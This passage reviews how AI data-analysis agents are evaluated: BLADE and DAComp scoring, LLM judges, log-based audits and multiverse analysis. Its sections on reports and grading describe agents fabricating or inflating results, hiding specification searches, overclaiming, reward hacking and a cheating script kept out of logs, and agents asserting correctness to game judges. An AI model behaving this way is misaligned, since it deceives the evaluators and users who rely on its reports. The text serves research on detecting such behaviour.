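- 246 *data transformations*, which turn raw columns into usable measures, such as calculating body mass index from height and weight
- 172 *statistical models*, each consisting of a type of model and the variables in it

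The football question alone has 16 variables, 77 transformations and 41 models.

BLADE also has 188 multiple-choice questions, which ask for the most or least justifiable of several options. All but 20 concern transformations. Some wrong answers are transformations meant for a different variable, which makes them easy to spot. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of benchmarks, notes that these questions measure whether a model recognises a good decision, which is separate from carrying out an analysis.

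### Matching an agent's work to the list

In BLADE's main task, the agent submits a list of conceptual variables, a function that transforms the data and a function that fits the model. The evaluator has to recognise an approved decision however the agent expresses it.

GPT-4o compares conceptual variables by their descriptions. "Player physicality" and "how physically imposing the player is" count as the same variable if they have the same role in the analysis.

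Transformations are harder to match, because programs that look different can compute the same thing. GPT-4o first splits the agent's code into single steps of seven kinds, such as filtering rows, deriving a new column or filling in missing values. The software then builds a *data-flow graph*, which links each step to the columns it uses and the columns it changes. Reordering steps that don't depend on each other doesn't change the graph.

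The software compares this graph with the approved ones in two ways. In *value matching*, if a column in the agent's graph has the same values as a column in an approved graph, all the steps that led to it count as correct. An agent that prepares the data correctly and then misses the last step gets credit for the earlier ones. *Graph matching* is looser because it requires the same operations on the same columns but ignores the numbers. A filter that keeps values above 0.45 matches one that keeps values above 0.5. It would also match a filter set at 5, so graph matching can give credit for a cutoff that no expert would defend.

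For statistical models, GPT-4o writes a short description of the agent's code and compares it with the approved models. A coarse match requires only the same type of model, while a finer match also depends on which conceptual variables the model includes.

Two members of the team checked 615 of GPT-4o's outputs and found it was right 97% of the time when translating code, 93% when matching variables and 92% when matching models. The grade for a model depends on both code translation and model matching, so if errors in the two steps are independent, both are right about 89% of the time.

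### Precision and coverage

*Precision* is the share of the agent's decisions that are on the approved list. *Coverage* is the share of the approved list that the agent's decisions include. If *G* is the approved list and *R*ᵢ is the set of decisions in run *i*, then

precision(*R*ᵢ) = |*R*ᵢ ∩ *G*| / |*R*ᵢ|

coverage@*k* = |(*R*₁ ∪ … ∪ *R*ₖ) ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

where the vertical bars give the number of items in a set. Precision is an average over runs, while coverage pools the decisions from *k* runs. BLADE uses ten.

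Suppose experts have approved twelve control variables for the reading programme. In a single run, an agent names five: last year's reading score, age, family income, the number of sessions attended and the distance from home to school. The experts approved only the first three, so precision is 3/5 = 0.6 and coverage is 3/12 = 0.25.

The low coverage isn't necessarily a fault, because a good analyst may need only one sound set of controls. Including all twelve could make the analysis worse if several of them measure nearly the same thing. Coverage becomes informative when it is pooled over many runs, because it then measures the range of approved controls the agent can name. If ten runs all name the same three, coverage stays at 0.25, and if together they name nine, it rises to 0.75. This range is useful when an evaluator wants the agent to propose specifications for a multiverse analysis,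 but someone who wants a single reliable answer should care more about precision.

BLADE combines the two in an F1 score, 2*pc*/(*p* + *c*), where *p* is average precision and *c* is coverage. This is 0.35 for the single run above. Each run submits only one statistical model, so BLADE calculates coverage for models by dividing the number of approved models the agent finds by the number of runs or the total number of approved models, whichever is smaller. The F1 score can rank the wrong agent higher. If a question has at least ten approved models, an agent that fits the same excellent model in all ten runs has a precision of 1, a coverage of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. An agent that fits ten different models, only four of them approved, has a precision, coverage and F1 of 0.4.

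### BLADE scores in 2024 and since

Gu and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4o, working as an agent that could run code and look at the output, had the highest F1 score, 44.8 out of 100. Among models that wrote the whole analysis in one turn, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 43.9.

The language models did worst at choosing statistical models, with precision below 35% and coverage over ten runs below 13%. Where the approved list is long enough, that is roughly one distinct approved model in ten attempts. For transformations, precision was below 60% and coverage below 27%. GPT-4o produced a non-empty analysis that ran in 96% of cases, so its main weakness was choosing analyses rather than writing working code. Agents that could explore the data covered more of the approved list than the same language models did in one turn. GPT-3.5 Turbo often fitted a model with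 a single explanatory variable and no controls.

Gu and colleagues did not score any expert's decisions against a list made by the other experts, so nobody knows whether 44.8 is far below what a good analyst would get.

All of the tested models are long out of date, but new scores on the same metrics are hard to find. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, from October 2026, still gives the original results. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, ran newer agents on BLADE's questions but had GPT-4o grade each analysis from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity. With standard statistical tools, the average scores were:

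| Agent | Model | Average score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.4 |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5.3 | 8.1 |

Newer models clearly do better, but these figures can't be converted into precision or coverage. GPT-4o compared each analysis with a gold-standard one, which partly brings back the single answer key that BLADE was meant to replace. The scores also depend on the agent's tools. When Singh and colleagues supplied regression models whose printed output is easier for an LLM to read, scores rose by 8% to 73%, with the largest gain for the weakest agent.

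*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) warns that some of the progress may come from leakage, since BLADE's datasets were already in the literature.

### DAComp's rubrics with several solution paths

BLADE grades an agent's choices but not what the agent concludes from them. The benchmark that Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DAComp*, introduced covers the conclusions too. It has 100 data analysis tasks, in which an agent gets a database and an open business question and writes a report. (A further 110 tasks concern data engineering.)

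The rubric for each task divides the question into requirements and then into sub-requirements. For each sub-requirement, experts list the *paths* they would accept, and each path has its own scoring items. Suppose an agent must determine whether staff turnover differs between departments. One path is a chi-squared test, which checks whether the differences are larger than chance would easily produce, and another is a plain comparison of percentages. An LLM judge chooses the path closest to what the agent did and applies only the items for that path, so an agent can get full marks using just one of the accepted methods.

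Each path has to be a different strategy. Analysing only some of the provinces, for example, doesn't count as a separate path from analysing all of them, because it is an incomplete version of the same strategy. On average, a task has 5.7 sub-requirements and 12.7 paths, or a little over two paths for each sub-requirement.

The rubric makes up 60% of the final score, and about two thirds of its weight is on accuracy. The other 40% comes from comparing the agent's report with five older reports on readability, analytical depth and charts. The score on each criterion is the number of older reports the agent's report beats minus the number that beat it, divided by five, with a minimum of zero. A report that beats three, ties with one and loses to one gets 0.4.

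### Valid paths that nobody listed

Experts can't list every valid approach in advance, so Lei and colleagues check accuracy in three ways, depending on how open the task is.

When a question has only one correct answer, such as the number of users who meet a condition, the rubric contains the exact figure. The experts have to run the analysis themselves before they write the rubric.

Some quantities have a well-defined procedure but more than one reasonable derivation, such as a conversion rate that can use different weights. For these quantities, the rubric lists the steps, and the judge checks the inputs, the order of operations, the aggregation and the treatment of missing values.

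For the most open tasks, the judge applies general principles, checking whether the method suits the question and the data, whether the agent carried it out correctly, and whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. Suppose the task is to find what drives sales and the only listed path is a regression. An agent can still earn full credit by using gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, and then estimating how much each variable contributes to the predictions.

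This protection applies to only a minority of scoring items, because most are of the first two kinds. Under the instructions to rubric authors, output that matches no valid path also gets no score for that part of the task. A new method is therefore protected only where the rubric author recognised that the question was open. Lei and colleagues checked that the listed paths covered every strategy in a sample of reports from five LLMs, but a more capable model may use a strategy that none of the five used.

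Requiring an exact figure can also cause a defensible choice to be graded as an error. In one task, the rubric required the agent to select job advertisements by searching both a column for education requirements and the text of the job descriptions, which gave 11,838 records. The agent searched only the column, found 9,073 records and got one point out of four. Lei and colleagues say the omission invalidated all the later analysis. But relying on the column made for that purpose seems defensible unless the question asked for both sources.

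### DAComp scores and the LLM judge

When Lei and colleagues published DAComp in December 2025, GPT-5 scored highest, with 50.8 out of 100. About 59% of the models' failures were errors in execution or calculation, and the rest were split evenly between planning and interpretation. In *Charts as Epistemic Actions for Experience-Driven Agentic Data Analysis* (October 2026), Wang, Weng and colleagues found that scores had since risen a great deal.

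| | GPT-5 (2025) | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 64.2 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 83.9 |
| Accuracy | 43.8 | 52.6 | 58.0 | 67.8 |
| Insightfulness | 56.9 | 68.9 | 72.4 | 81.8 |
| Readability | 43.6 | 90.8 | 94.6 | 98.0 |
| Analytical depth | 76.8 | 89.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| Charts | 27.4 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 75.7 |
| **Overall** | **50.8** | **69.8** | **73.2** | **82.2** |

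*The first three rows come from the rubric and the next three from the comparison with older reports. The last three columns are the baseline agents of Wang and colleagues, without their added method.*

The overall scores exaggerate the improvement in analysis. A rough calculation from the published weights suggests that, for each of the three newer models, more than half the gain over GPT-5 comes from the comparison with older reports. Lei and colleagues assembled those reports from the output of earlier LLMs, and the newer models beat nearly all of them on readability and depth. Accuracy rose by 9 to 24 points. Wang and colleagues also used a different agent framework, which may account for some of the change.

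The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test it, Lei and colleagues had people grade 300 model responses on more than 7,000 rubric items. The judge agreed with the human graders almost as closely as they agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.83 versus 0.91). When the judge graded the same reports eight times, the standard deviation of a model's score was at most 0.3 points.

The choice of judge affected the scores much more. Across five judges, GPT-5's score ranged from 53.7 to 71.6 on the same reports. But the ranking of the seven tested models hardly changed. Three of the four alternative judges gave the same order as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the fourth swapped one pair. Evaluators can therefore trust the rankings more than the scores, and should not compare scores from different judges.

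These tests show that the judge applies the rubric much as people do, but not whether the rubric includes every defensible path, because the human graders used the same rubric.

### Sound choices missing from the list

BLADE's precision counts an option that no expert considered the same as one that experts rejected. In the reading programme example, two of the agent's five control variables are not on the list. One, the number of sessions attended, is a clear mistake. Children attend because they got a place, so holding attendance constant removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. The other, distance from home to school, does no harm if the town recorded it before drawing lots. The experts may not have considered it.

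Precision is therefore better read as a rough lower limit on the share of decisions that are defensible. The survey *Measuring Data Science Automation* (2025) makes the related criticism that matching an agent's steps to expert solutions limits how far the agent can change the way a task is done. A benchmark that rewards only familiar methods tends to underrate agents that find better ones.

An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping the options experts rejected as well as those they approved. BLADE's reviews produced both. The evaluator can then sort the agent's decisions into approved, rejected and unlisted, and ask experts to review only the unlisted ones. The list would grow with each agent tested, so the evaluator would have to rescore earlier agents to keep the comparison fair.

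### Disagreement over what belongs on the list

The length of the list of approved options depends on how many experts must accept an option. Suppose each expert independently has a 90% chance of accepting a particular choice. If approval must be unanimous, the choice has a 59% chance of being approved by a panel of five but only a 35% chance with a panel of ten, so adding experts shortens the list. If one expert's approval is enough, adding experts lengthens the list but also lets in more mistakes.

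Relying on one senior expert doesn't solve this. *SciΠvot* (2026), a benchmark of research decisions, uses a senior researcher's correction as the answer key. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs chose between two plans in each of 248 cases. They picked the senior researcher's plan in 73%, when guessing would give about 50%, and were marked wrong in the rest. They knew the projects only from the written record, so some of their misses probably reflect missing background rather than a different judgment.

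As with verdicts, an evaluator can record the share of experts who accept each option, which separates contested choices from those nearly everyone rejects.

### Sound choices that don't fit together

An agent can also choose an approved option for every decision and still produce a bad analysis. Suppose the children who missed the reading test are mostly from poorer families. One analyst estimates their missing scores. Another leaves them out and gives extra weight to the poorer children who did take the test, so that the sample still resembles all the applicants. Either method is reasonable on its own, but an agent that uses both corrects for the same gap twice, and poorer children then count for too much in the result.

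BLADE's metrics score variables, transformations and models separately, so they would not detect choices that are each approved but don't work together. DAComp has a similar weakness, because its judge selects a path for each sub-requirement separately. A rubric can also penalize a valid analysis. If an exact figure in a later part of the rubric is based on one path in an earlier part, an agent that took another approved path will get a different number and lose points. Six sub-requirements with two paths each give 64 combinations, and experts are unlikely to have calculated the figures for all of them.

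BLADE's data format links each approved model to one series of transformations, so an evaluator could apply a stricter test that requires the agent's model and transformations to match the same approved analysis. This would catch the double correction, but it would also reject sound combinations that no expert used. A reviewer has to read the whole specification to judge those combinations.

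## Grading the record of the work

A reviewer who reads a whole specification still sees only the analysis the agent chose to report. The record of the run also contains the agent's messages, its code, all its outputs and the analyses it discarded. Human researchers rarely keep such a complete record, but agents produce one as they work. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends adding the grader's input, rubric and decision to the record so that others can check the grading too.

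### What a report leaves out

A report looks the same whether the agent calculated its numbers or made them up, but an evaluator can check the record for the code that produced them. *VeriLoop* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) checked seven showcase papers by an autonomous research system called AI-Researcher. Across three of them, it found 25 table entries that were either missing from the logs or higher than the logged results.

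An agent that recalls a published finding instead of analysing the data, as some did in the pilot runs of Bertran and colleagues, also leaves no calculation behind. An agent that looks at the data and then ignores what it found is harder to spot. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the evidence for the correct answer from benchmark items. Claude agents noticed that the evidence was gone but often gave the original answer anyway, and they still received 77% of the benchmark's credit.

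Reports also omit choices. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine learning research and write it up. Both occasionally generated their own datasets, or used only part of the data provided, without saying so in the paper. Both also tended to report the experiments that did well on the test data, which is much like p-hacking. An LLM auditor that saw only the finished paper detected such problems with 51% accuracy, which is about chance. Its accuracy was 74% when it also had the logs and code.

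AI analysts sometimes claim more than their results support. In a case described by Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, The AI Scientist tried to reduce the computation needed to train neural networks without losing accuracy. Accuracy rose, but so did the computation, and its paper still reported improved training efficiency. In a particle-physics task from *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), an agent correctly rejected a false belief that the researchers had planted, but then defended its choice of measurement with three claims that its own tables contradicted.

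### Screening nearly 5,000 transcripts

Bertran and colleagues had an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, screen all 4,946 of their runs. For each run, the judge read the full transcript, including the code and its output, and compared it with the final report. It scored the analysis from 0 to 10 on 13 dimensions, such as whether the agent estimated the right quantity, handled uncertainty properly and drew a conclusion its estimate supported. If the judge couldn't find the results the agent claimed to have produced, it had to give zero on every dimension. The judge also gave each run an overall verdict, and 3,303 runs (67%) passed.

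The failure rate depended heavily on the agent's instructions:

| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Favourable | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| **All runs** | **21** | **23** | **22** | **53** | **57** |

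*Percentage of runs that failed the screening, by type of prompt.*

The judge rejected about 22% of runs when the prompt was neutral or only expressed an opinion about the hypothesis. It rejected more than half when the prompt told the agent to search for the specification that best supported the hypothesis. The strongest version of that prompt also told the agent to achieve this aim by any means and to keep it out of the report. The judge noted specification searches and exaggerated conclusions much more often in the runs it rejected than in those it passed.

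Still, more than 40% of the runs in which the agent was told to search passed. None of the dimensions in the published prompt covers how the agent chose its reported analysis from the ones it tried. An agent could therefore run a long search, report one well-executed result and score well on every dimension.

The judge also did not reliably catch one simple kind of error. In fewer than 1% of the analyses, the agent confused the direction of the effect, for example by calling the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. Bertran and colleagues corrected these cases with code that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction. They acknowledge that the best way to evaluate an LLM auditor is an open question.

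### Sound analyses with a hidden history

Miao and colleagues tested how much reviewers can detect without the record. Each of their agents, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, fitted 100 specifications over ten rounds and picked one to report. Another agent then checked the chosen analysis and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. Reviewers received a summary about as detailed as a published paper, covering the outcome, sample, controls, model and standard errors. They judged whether the analysis contained a methodological error serious enough that nobody should trust the estimate.

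GPT-5.4 passed 137 of the 160 analyses. Each of 40 sampled analyses went to three reviewers with PhD-level statistical training, and 31 were passed by a majority of their reviewers. The agents had prompts with opposing beliefs and often reached opposing conclusions, but GPT-5.4's pass rate did not differ significantly between the two sides.

These pass rates are weaker evidence of soundness than they look, because the experts hardly agreed on which analyses were faulty. Their average AC1, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.30. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that two experts agreed on about 60% of the analyses, only slightly more than the 57% expected if they had passed the same share at random. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert majority on 28 of the 40 analyses (AC1 of 0.52), but a similar calculation suggests that it passed about five of the nine that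 the majority rejected.

Even perfect reviewers would have missed the selection, because each summary described only one of the 100 specifications. If an agent reported 2.8 for the reading programme because it was the highest of the four estimates, a reviewer would find nothing wrong with the analysis, and only the record would contain the other three. An evaluator therefore has to assess the reported analysis separately from how the agent chose it.

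### Linking claims to tests

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, October 2026) grades how an agent handles evidence using only the record of its run, not its final score. The method is relevant here because it needs no answer key. Shi, Ji and colleagues applied it to 119 existing runs on 12 tasks, in which agents further trained a small language model, optimised chip designs or tried to break a record for training speed. These are engineering and machine learning tasks, not statistical analyses, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the same agents would analyse the reading programme.

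An LLM reads the record a few steps at a time and notes two kinds of item. *Propositions* are things the agent states, such as beliefs, predictions and questions. *Acts* are things it does, such as running a test or changing a design. Every note has to quote the record, and software discards any note whose quotation doesn't appear in it word for word. The LLM then answers narrow questions, such as whether a particular test bears on a particular proposition. It answers each question three times, and the majority answer is used.

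Software turns these answers into a graph that links each proposition to the acts that test it. Each proposition starts as untested, and only evidence from an executed act can change it to supported or contradicted. If an agent wrote that the reading programme helped boys more than girls, it would get no credit for the claim unless it had run an analysis that compared the two groups.

Most of the scores follow one rule:

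score = opportunities taken / opportunities offered

An opportunity is a situation that calls for a particular response. Each experiment, for example, is an opportunity to read the result and draw a conclusion. In one run, 33 of the agent's 59 checks changed the standing of a proposition it had written down. The agent also read and judged the results of 30 of its 62 experiments without later withdrawing its judgment. The average of these two rates, 0.52, is the run's score for experiments. The agent dealt properly with all three of its contradicted ideas, but it got no score for this because a rate based on fewer than five opportunities doesn't count.

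Shi and colleagues report four scores and never combine them:

- *Evidence*: whether the agent's beliefs rest on results it has seen, and claim no more than those results showed
- *Experiment*: whether its experiments answer questions it has written down, and whether it reads the results
- *Revision*: whether it repairs an idea that the evidence contradicted, or explains why the idea failed
- *No reward hacking*: whether it avoids manipulating the evaluation, for instance by training on test questions

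The last score is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the number of violations, so a single violation halves it. The table gives the averages for the language-model training tasks.

| Agent's model | Evidence | Experiment | Revision | No reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | no score | 0.83 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.60 (one run) | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
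| GPT-5.5 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Claude Opus 5 has the highest score for evidence and by far the lowest for experiments. The low score probably reflects hidden reasoning more than poor research. Every experiment counts as an opportunity whether or not the agent recorded a prediction, so a model scores badly if its record leaves out its reasoning, even if that reasoning was careful. The score is comparable only between models whose records contain similar amounts of reasoning.

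### Most claimed improvements were not real

For some tasks, the logs also contained the true result of every experiment, so Shi and colleagues could check the agents' conclusions. Of the results that agents read as improvements, 16% on the training-speed task and 29% on chip design had beaten the run's best result so far. This standard may be a little harsh, since an experiment could improve on the version it modified without beating the run's best.

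On the training-speed task, the agents' judgments were still somewhat informative, because only 1% of the results they read as no improvement were real gains. The main problem was noise, since rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did. Of the 324 follow-up experiments on this task, 194 extended a gain that wasn't real. On chip design, experiments that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real gains than those they didn't comment on (29% against 31%).

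An agent comparing regressions could similarly mistake a small difference between two noisy estimates for a finding. In statistical work, however, an evaluator usually has no true result to check the agent's interpretation against.

### How reliable the scores are

The organisers of the language-model training benchmark had ruled on whether each run cheated, so Shi and colleagues could check the reward-hacking score against independent judgments. The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the organisers had judged to be cheating. It also flagged 13 of the other 80 runs, but these aren't necessarily false alarms, because the organisers looked only for test questions in the training data and the use of forbidden models. The method also counts offences such as rerunning one recipe with different random seeds and keeping the best result, which is close to p-hacking.

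Regrading changed scores by a median of 0.04 with the same judge and 0.08 with a different one. But in a small sample of chip-design runs, changing the judge moved the evidence score by 0.16 on average. That is about as much as scores differed between agent models on the language-model training tasks (0.15). As with DAComp, evaluators therefore shouldn't compare scores from different judges. The method is also expensive because each run takes a median of 652 calls to the judge.

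Adapting this method to statistical analysis would take some work. Shi and colleagues found fewer propositions in runs where agents mostly adjusted numerical settings, because the agents expressed their reasoning through the values they tried. An AI analyst that fits twenty regressions with little comment would also leave few propositions to find.

### How well audit agents find errors

An *audit agent* can search the record, run code and look for evidence against particular claims. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on reports about classifying variable stars. The researchers took 50 claims from each of three research systems' reports and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. For the researchers' own system, an auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol found the altered claims almost perfectly when it had the record (an F1 score of 0.965), but its F1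 was 0.268 when it had only the report.

The organisation of the record also affected how well the auditors did. They did worse on records from the other two systems, which scattered results across notebooks and folders. One altered report omitted a warning that the agent had used the same data both to choose its model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the omission, though the evidence was in the record.

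Audit agents also helped people. Queen and colleagues gave eight reviewers an hour to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had only the paper and its code submitted 21 findings, one of which matched a planted error. The four who also had an audit agent submitted 33, of which 14 matched. The groups were small, and some of the unmatched findings may have been real errors in the original paper. Queen and colleagues also developed the system that did best. An altered number is also easier to check than a poor choice of control variables.

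*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared an LLM auditor with ordinary software checks. One check traced every number in a report to the results file and the log. It caught all 49 reports in which these sources differed, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three. The LLM auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result from the code, although two of its flags rested on wrong calculations. Rerunning the code caught 70 of the 74 faulty reports.

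In a separate test on data tables, the LLM auditor missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, because finding duplicates requires comparing many rows. An auditor that only reads the file could easily miss children who appear twice in the reading programme's data, while a line of code would find them. A rule-based check written from the data's documentation caught 92 of 140 faulty tables, the LLM auditor caught 65, and the two together caught 112.

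Errors that agents make on their own may be harder to find than planted ones. *PaperAnchor* (2026) covers errors that writing agents made without being asked to. People recomputed 122 numbers from the raw files and found that 16 were wrong. Automatic recomputation and an audit agent each caught most of these errors but missed different ones. Audit agents' answers also need checking. A second audit of 40 errors reported by an earlier one reached different conclusions about 17 of them. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had followed instructions for calculating a closely related quantity instead of the right one.

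### When the judge is wrong

A judge can appear to detect errors just because it flags many runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in simulated customer-support runs and showed a small LLM judge only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. But the corresponding clean runs had the same requests and replies, so it would have flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on clean runs from the rate on faulty ones, which gives zero here. When told to check each step, the same model found every fault of these types and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

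The wording of the task can change the number of false alarms. Dong asked an auditor to review code for single steps of larger scientific problems. When the task description opened with the whole problem, the auditor flagged 69% of the correct programs at least once in eight readings, sometimes because the code for one step didn't solve the whole problem. When the description named only the step, the auditor flagged 36%, but the share of defective programs it caught also fell, from 88% to 73%.

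Faults in the test can also produce apparent false alarms. Of the 74 reports in Dong's study that were meant to be correct, the auditor flagged 12, and eight of those flags pointed to real defects that Dong had introduced by accident. Anyone who measures a judge's false-alarm rate should read the flags before counting them as mistakes.

Long inputs can lead a judge to invent errors. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted typos, reversed statements and absurd phrases in academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. Given a large batch of papers, it reported absurdities that appeared in none of them, including a "telepathic squirrel". Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches and an automatic check of every finding against the source text. The quotation check in Open-Endedness Bench serves the same purpose, though it can't detect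 when the judge misinterprets a genuine quotation.

People don't always agree on what counts as an error in a record either. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two annotators labelled errors in agents' attempts at reasoning problems and agreed on 86.8% of the decisions, with a kappa of 0.47. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as a judge, agreed with them slightly more often (88.0%, kappa of 0.54). That is a reasonable result, but a judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so they can't in general be carried over from one agent to another (*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, 2026). An evaluator who adds a new agent to a comparison should also have people check a random sample of its records.

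### Judges that share the analyst's model

LLM judges tend to favour work by their own model or by models from the same developer. *GAUGE* (2026) compares the scores that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gave to the same agents. The two judges ranked the agents almost identically, but the Claude judge favoured Claude agents over other agents by 0.75 points more on a seven-point scale than the GPT judge did. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that hiding the model's identity removed only about 8% of the bias in a test on medical answers.

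A judge may also prefer its own family's work because that work is better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality. The screening by Bertran and colleagues has this problem. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts, and under neutral prompts it failed 5% of Sonnet's runs but 19% to 29% of the others'. Sonnet may have been lenient with itself, or it may have been the best of the four analysts. It also failed 29% of the runs by Claude Haiku 4.5, which is some evidence against a preference for the whole family. A second judge from another developer would have helped separate these explanations. Miao and colleagues took a similar precaution by having an OpenAI model review the work of a Claude agent.

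A reviewer needs to see more than what the analyst selected, even if it is a different model. Rasheed and colleagues point out that reviewer agents often work from the same evidence as the writer, so they check whether a paper is internally consistent and miss errors made earlier.

### Agents that write for the grader

Agents trained on a judge's scores can learn to raise those scores without doing better work. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes models that earned credit by asserting that their answers were correct. When an LLM regraded the answers, told to ignore such assertions and quote supporting text, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. An AI analyst could similarly learn to write that it had tested its result thoroughly, whether or not it had.

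A better judge reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained model beat its original version when strong judges applied a rubric, but lost when similar judges compared the answers without one. The training had improved what the rubric listed at the expense of other qualities, such as factual precision and conciseness.

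*Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests detecting the problem by grading the agent throughout training with a second, stronger judge from another developer. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's scores fall, the agent is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its work. A constant bias in either judge could not cause this divergence.

Shi and colleagues designed their scoring rules to resist this kind of behaviour. An agent gains nothing by stating many trivial hypotheses, citing its own earlier thoughts as evidence or admitting a mistake without changing the work. But none of the agents they graded knew about the rules, so nobody knows how far training on them could raise an agent's scores. The rules also can't cover work that happens outside the record. The one cheating run that the method missed used a script that never entered the log,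 so an evaluator should record everything the agent runs, with a system the agent can't control.

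## Locating a conclusion among the defensible analyses

A complete record contains only the analyses that the agent ran. An evaluator has to run other defensible analyses to see how the reported result compares with them.

### Running every combination

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) named this approach. The analyst lists the decision points and the reasonable options at each one, removes inconsistent combinations, runs the rest and examines the whole distribution of results.

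Steegen et al. used as their example one of the two menstrual-cycle papers that Gelman and Loken compared, the one that contrasted days 7–14 with days 17–25. It reported that single women at a fertile point in their cycle were less religious than other single women, and that the reverse held for women in relationships (p = 0.012 in the first of its two samples). Steegen et al. found five forks in the analysis of that sample: which days count as fertile (five options), how to estimate when the next period starts (two), who counts as single (three), whether to exclude women with irregular cycles (three) and whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates (two). They took the options from the original researchers' other papers where they could.

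That makes 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations. Sixty were inconsistent, for instance because they used a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to include her but her calculated cycle length to date her next period. Of the remaining 120, only 7 gave a significant result. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, roughly as expected if there were no effect.

A multiverse analysis also shows which analytic choices change the result. In the second sample, 49% of 210 combinations gave a significant result for social attitudes, and much of the split came from how one survey answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", was classified. The result was nearly always significant when Steegen et al. counted women who gave this answer as single, but not when they counted them as being in a relationship. A clearer survey question would have removed this choice and cut the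 first sample's multiverse from 120 combinations to 40. Preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data, would not have exposed the problem, because it doesn't show what the other analyses would have found.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a closely related method in *Specification curve analysis*. A *specification curve* plots the estimates from lowest to highest, with a chart underneath that marks the choices behind each one. Readers can then see whether, for example, all the negative estimates use the same measure. The curve includes only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant with the others.

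The analyst can also test the curve as a whole. Gao and Xiao did this for a published study of a policy that took effect on a single date, where all 216 specifications gave a positive estimate. They recalculated the estimates as if the policy had started on each of 172 other dates, and compared the real curve with the fake ones. The real median was unusually high (p = 0.035). But with fake dates closer to the real one, the p-value was 0.09, so the result of testing the whole multiverse also depends on the analyst's choices.

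### Options that aren't equivalent

Marco Del Giudice and Steven Gangestad argued in 2021 that analysts should not pool options that aren't equivalent. As Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman summarise the argument in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, two options are not equivalent if they measure something with different accuracy, estimate different effects, or differ in precision. In the reading programme, a teacher's impression is probably a poorer measure of reading than a test. Holding the number of sessions attended constant changes the effect being estimated, and leaving out the absent children shrinks the sample.

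Suppose 100 specifications leave attendance out of the model and give estimates near 2.5 points, while another 100 hold it constant and give estimates near 0.5. The pooled median is about 1.5, but none of the 200 analyses gives an estimate near that. Most of the wide spread comes from mixing two questions, though it could be mistaken for uncertainty about the programme.

Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort the choices at each fork into three types, and the University of Pennsylvania's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a set of course slides, gives a rule for each:

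- If there is good reason to think the options are equivalent, pool them.
- If some options are clearly worse, leave those out.
- If it is uncertain whether the options are equivalent, treat the analysis as exploratory, and consider drawing separate curves.

The uncertain type is probably the most common, because social scientists are often unsure which variables cause which. An analyst who follows the last rule may therefore end up with a dozen small multiverses that nobody can read together. Rohrer and colleagues also worry that researchers could decide which options are equivalent based on which ones support their result. Steegen et al. are more permissive and would include every plausible option, even if some seem better than others, dropping the alternatives only when one choice is clearly right.

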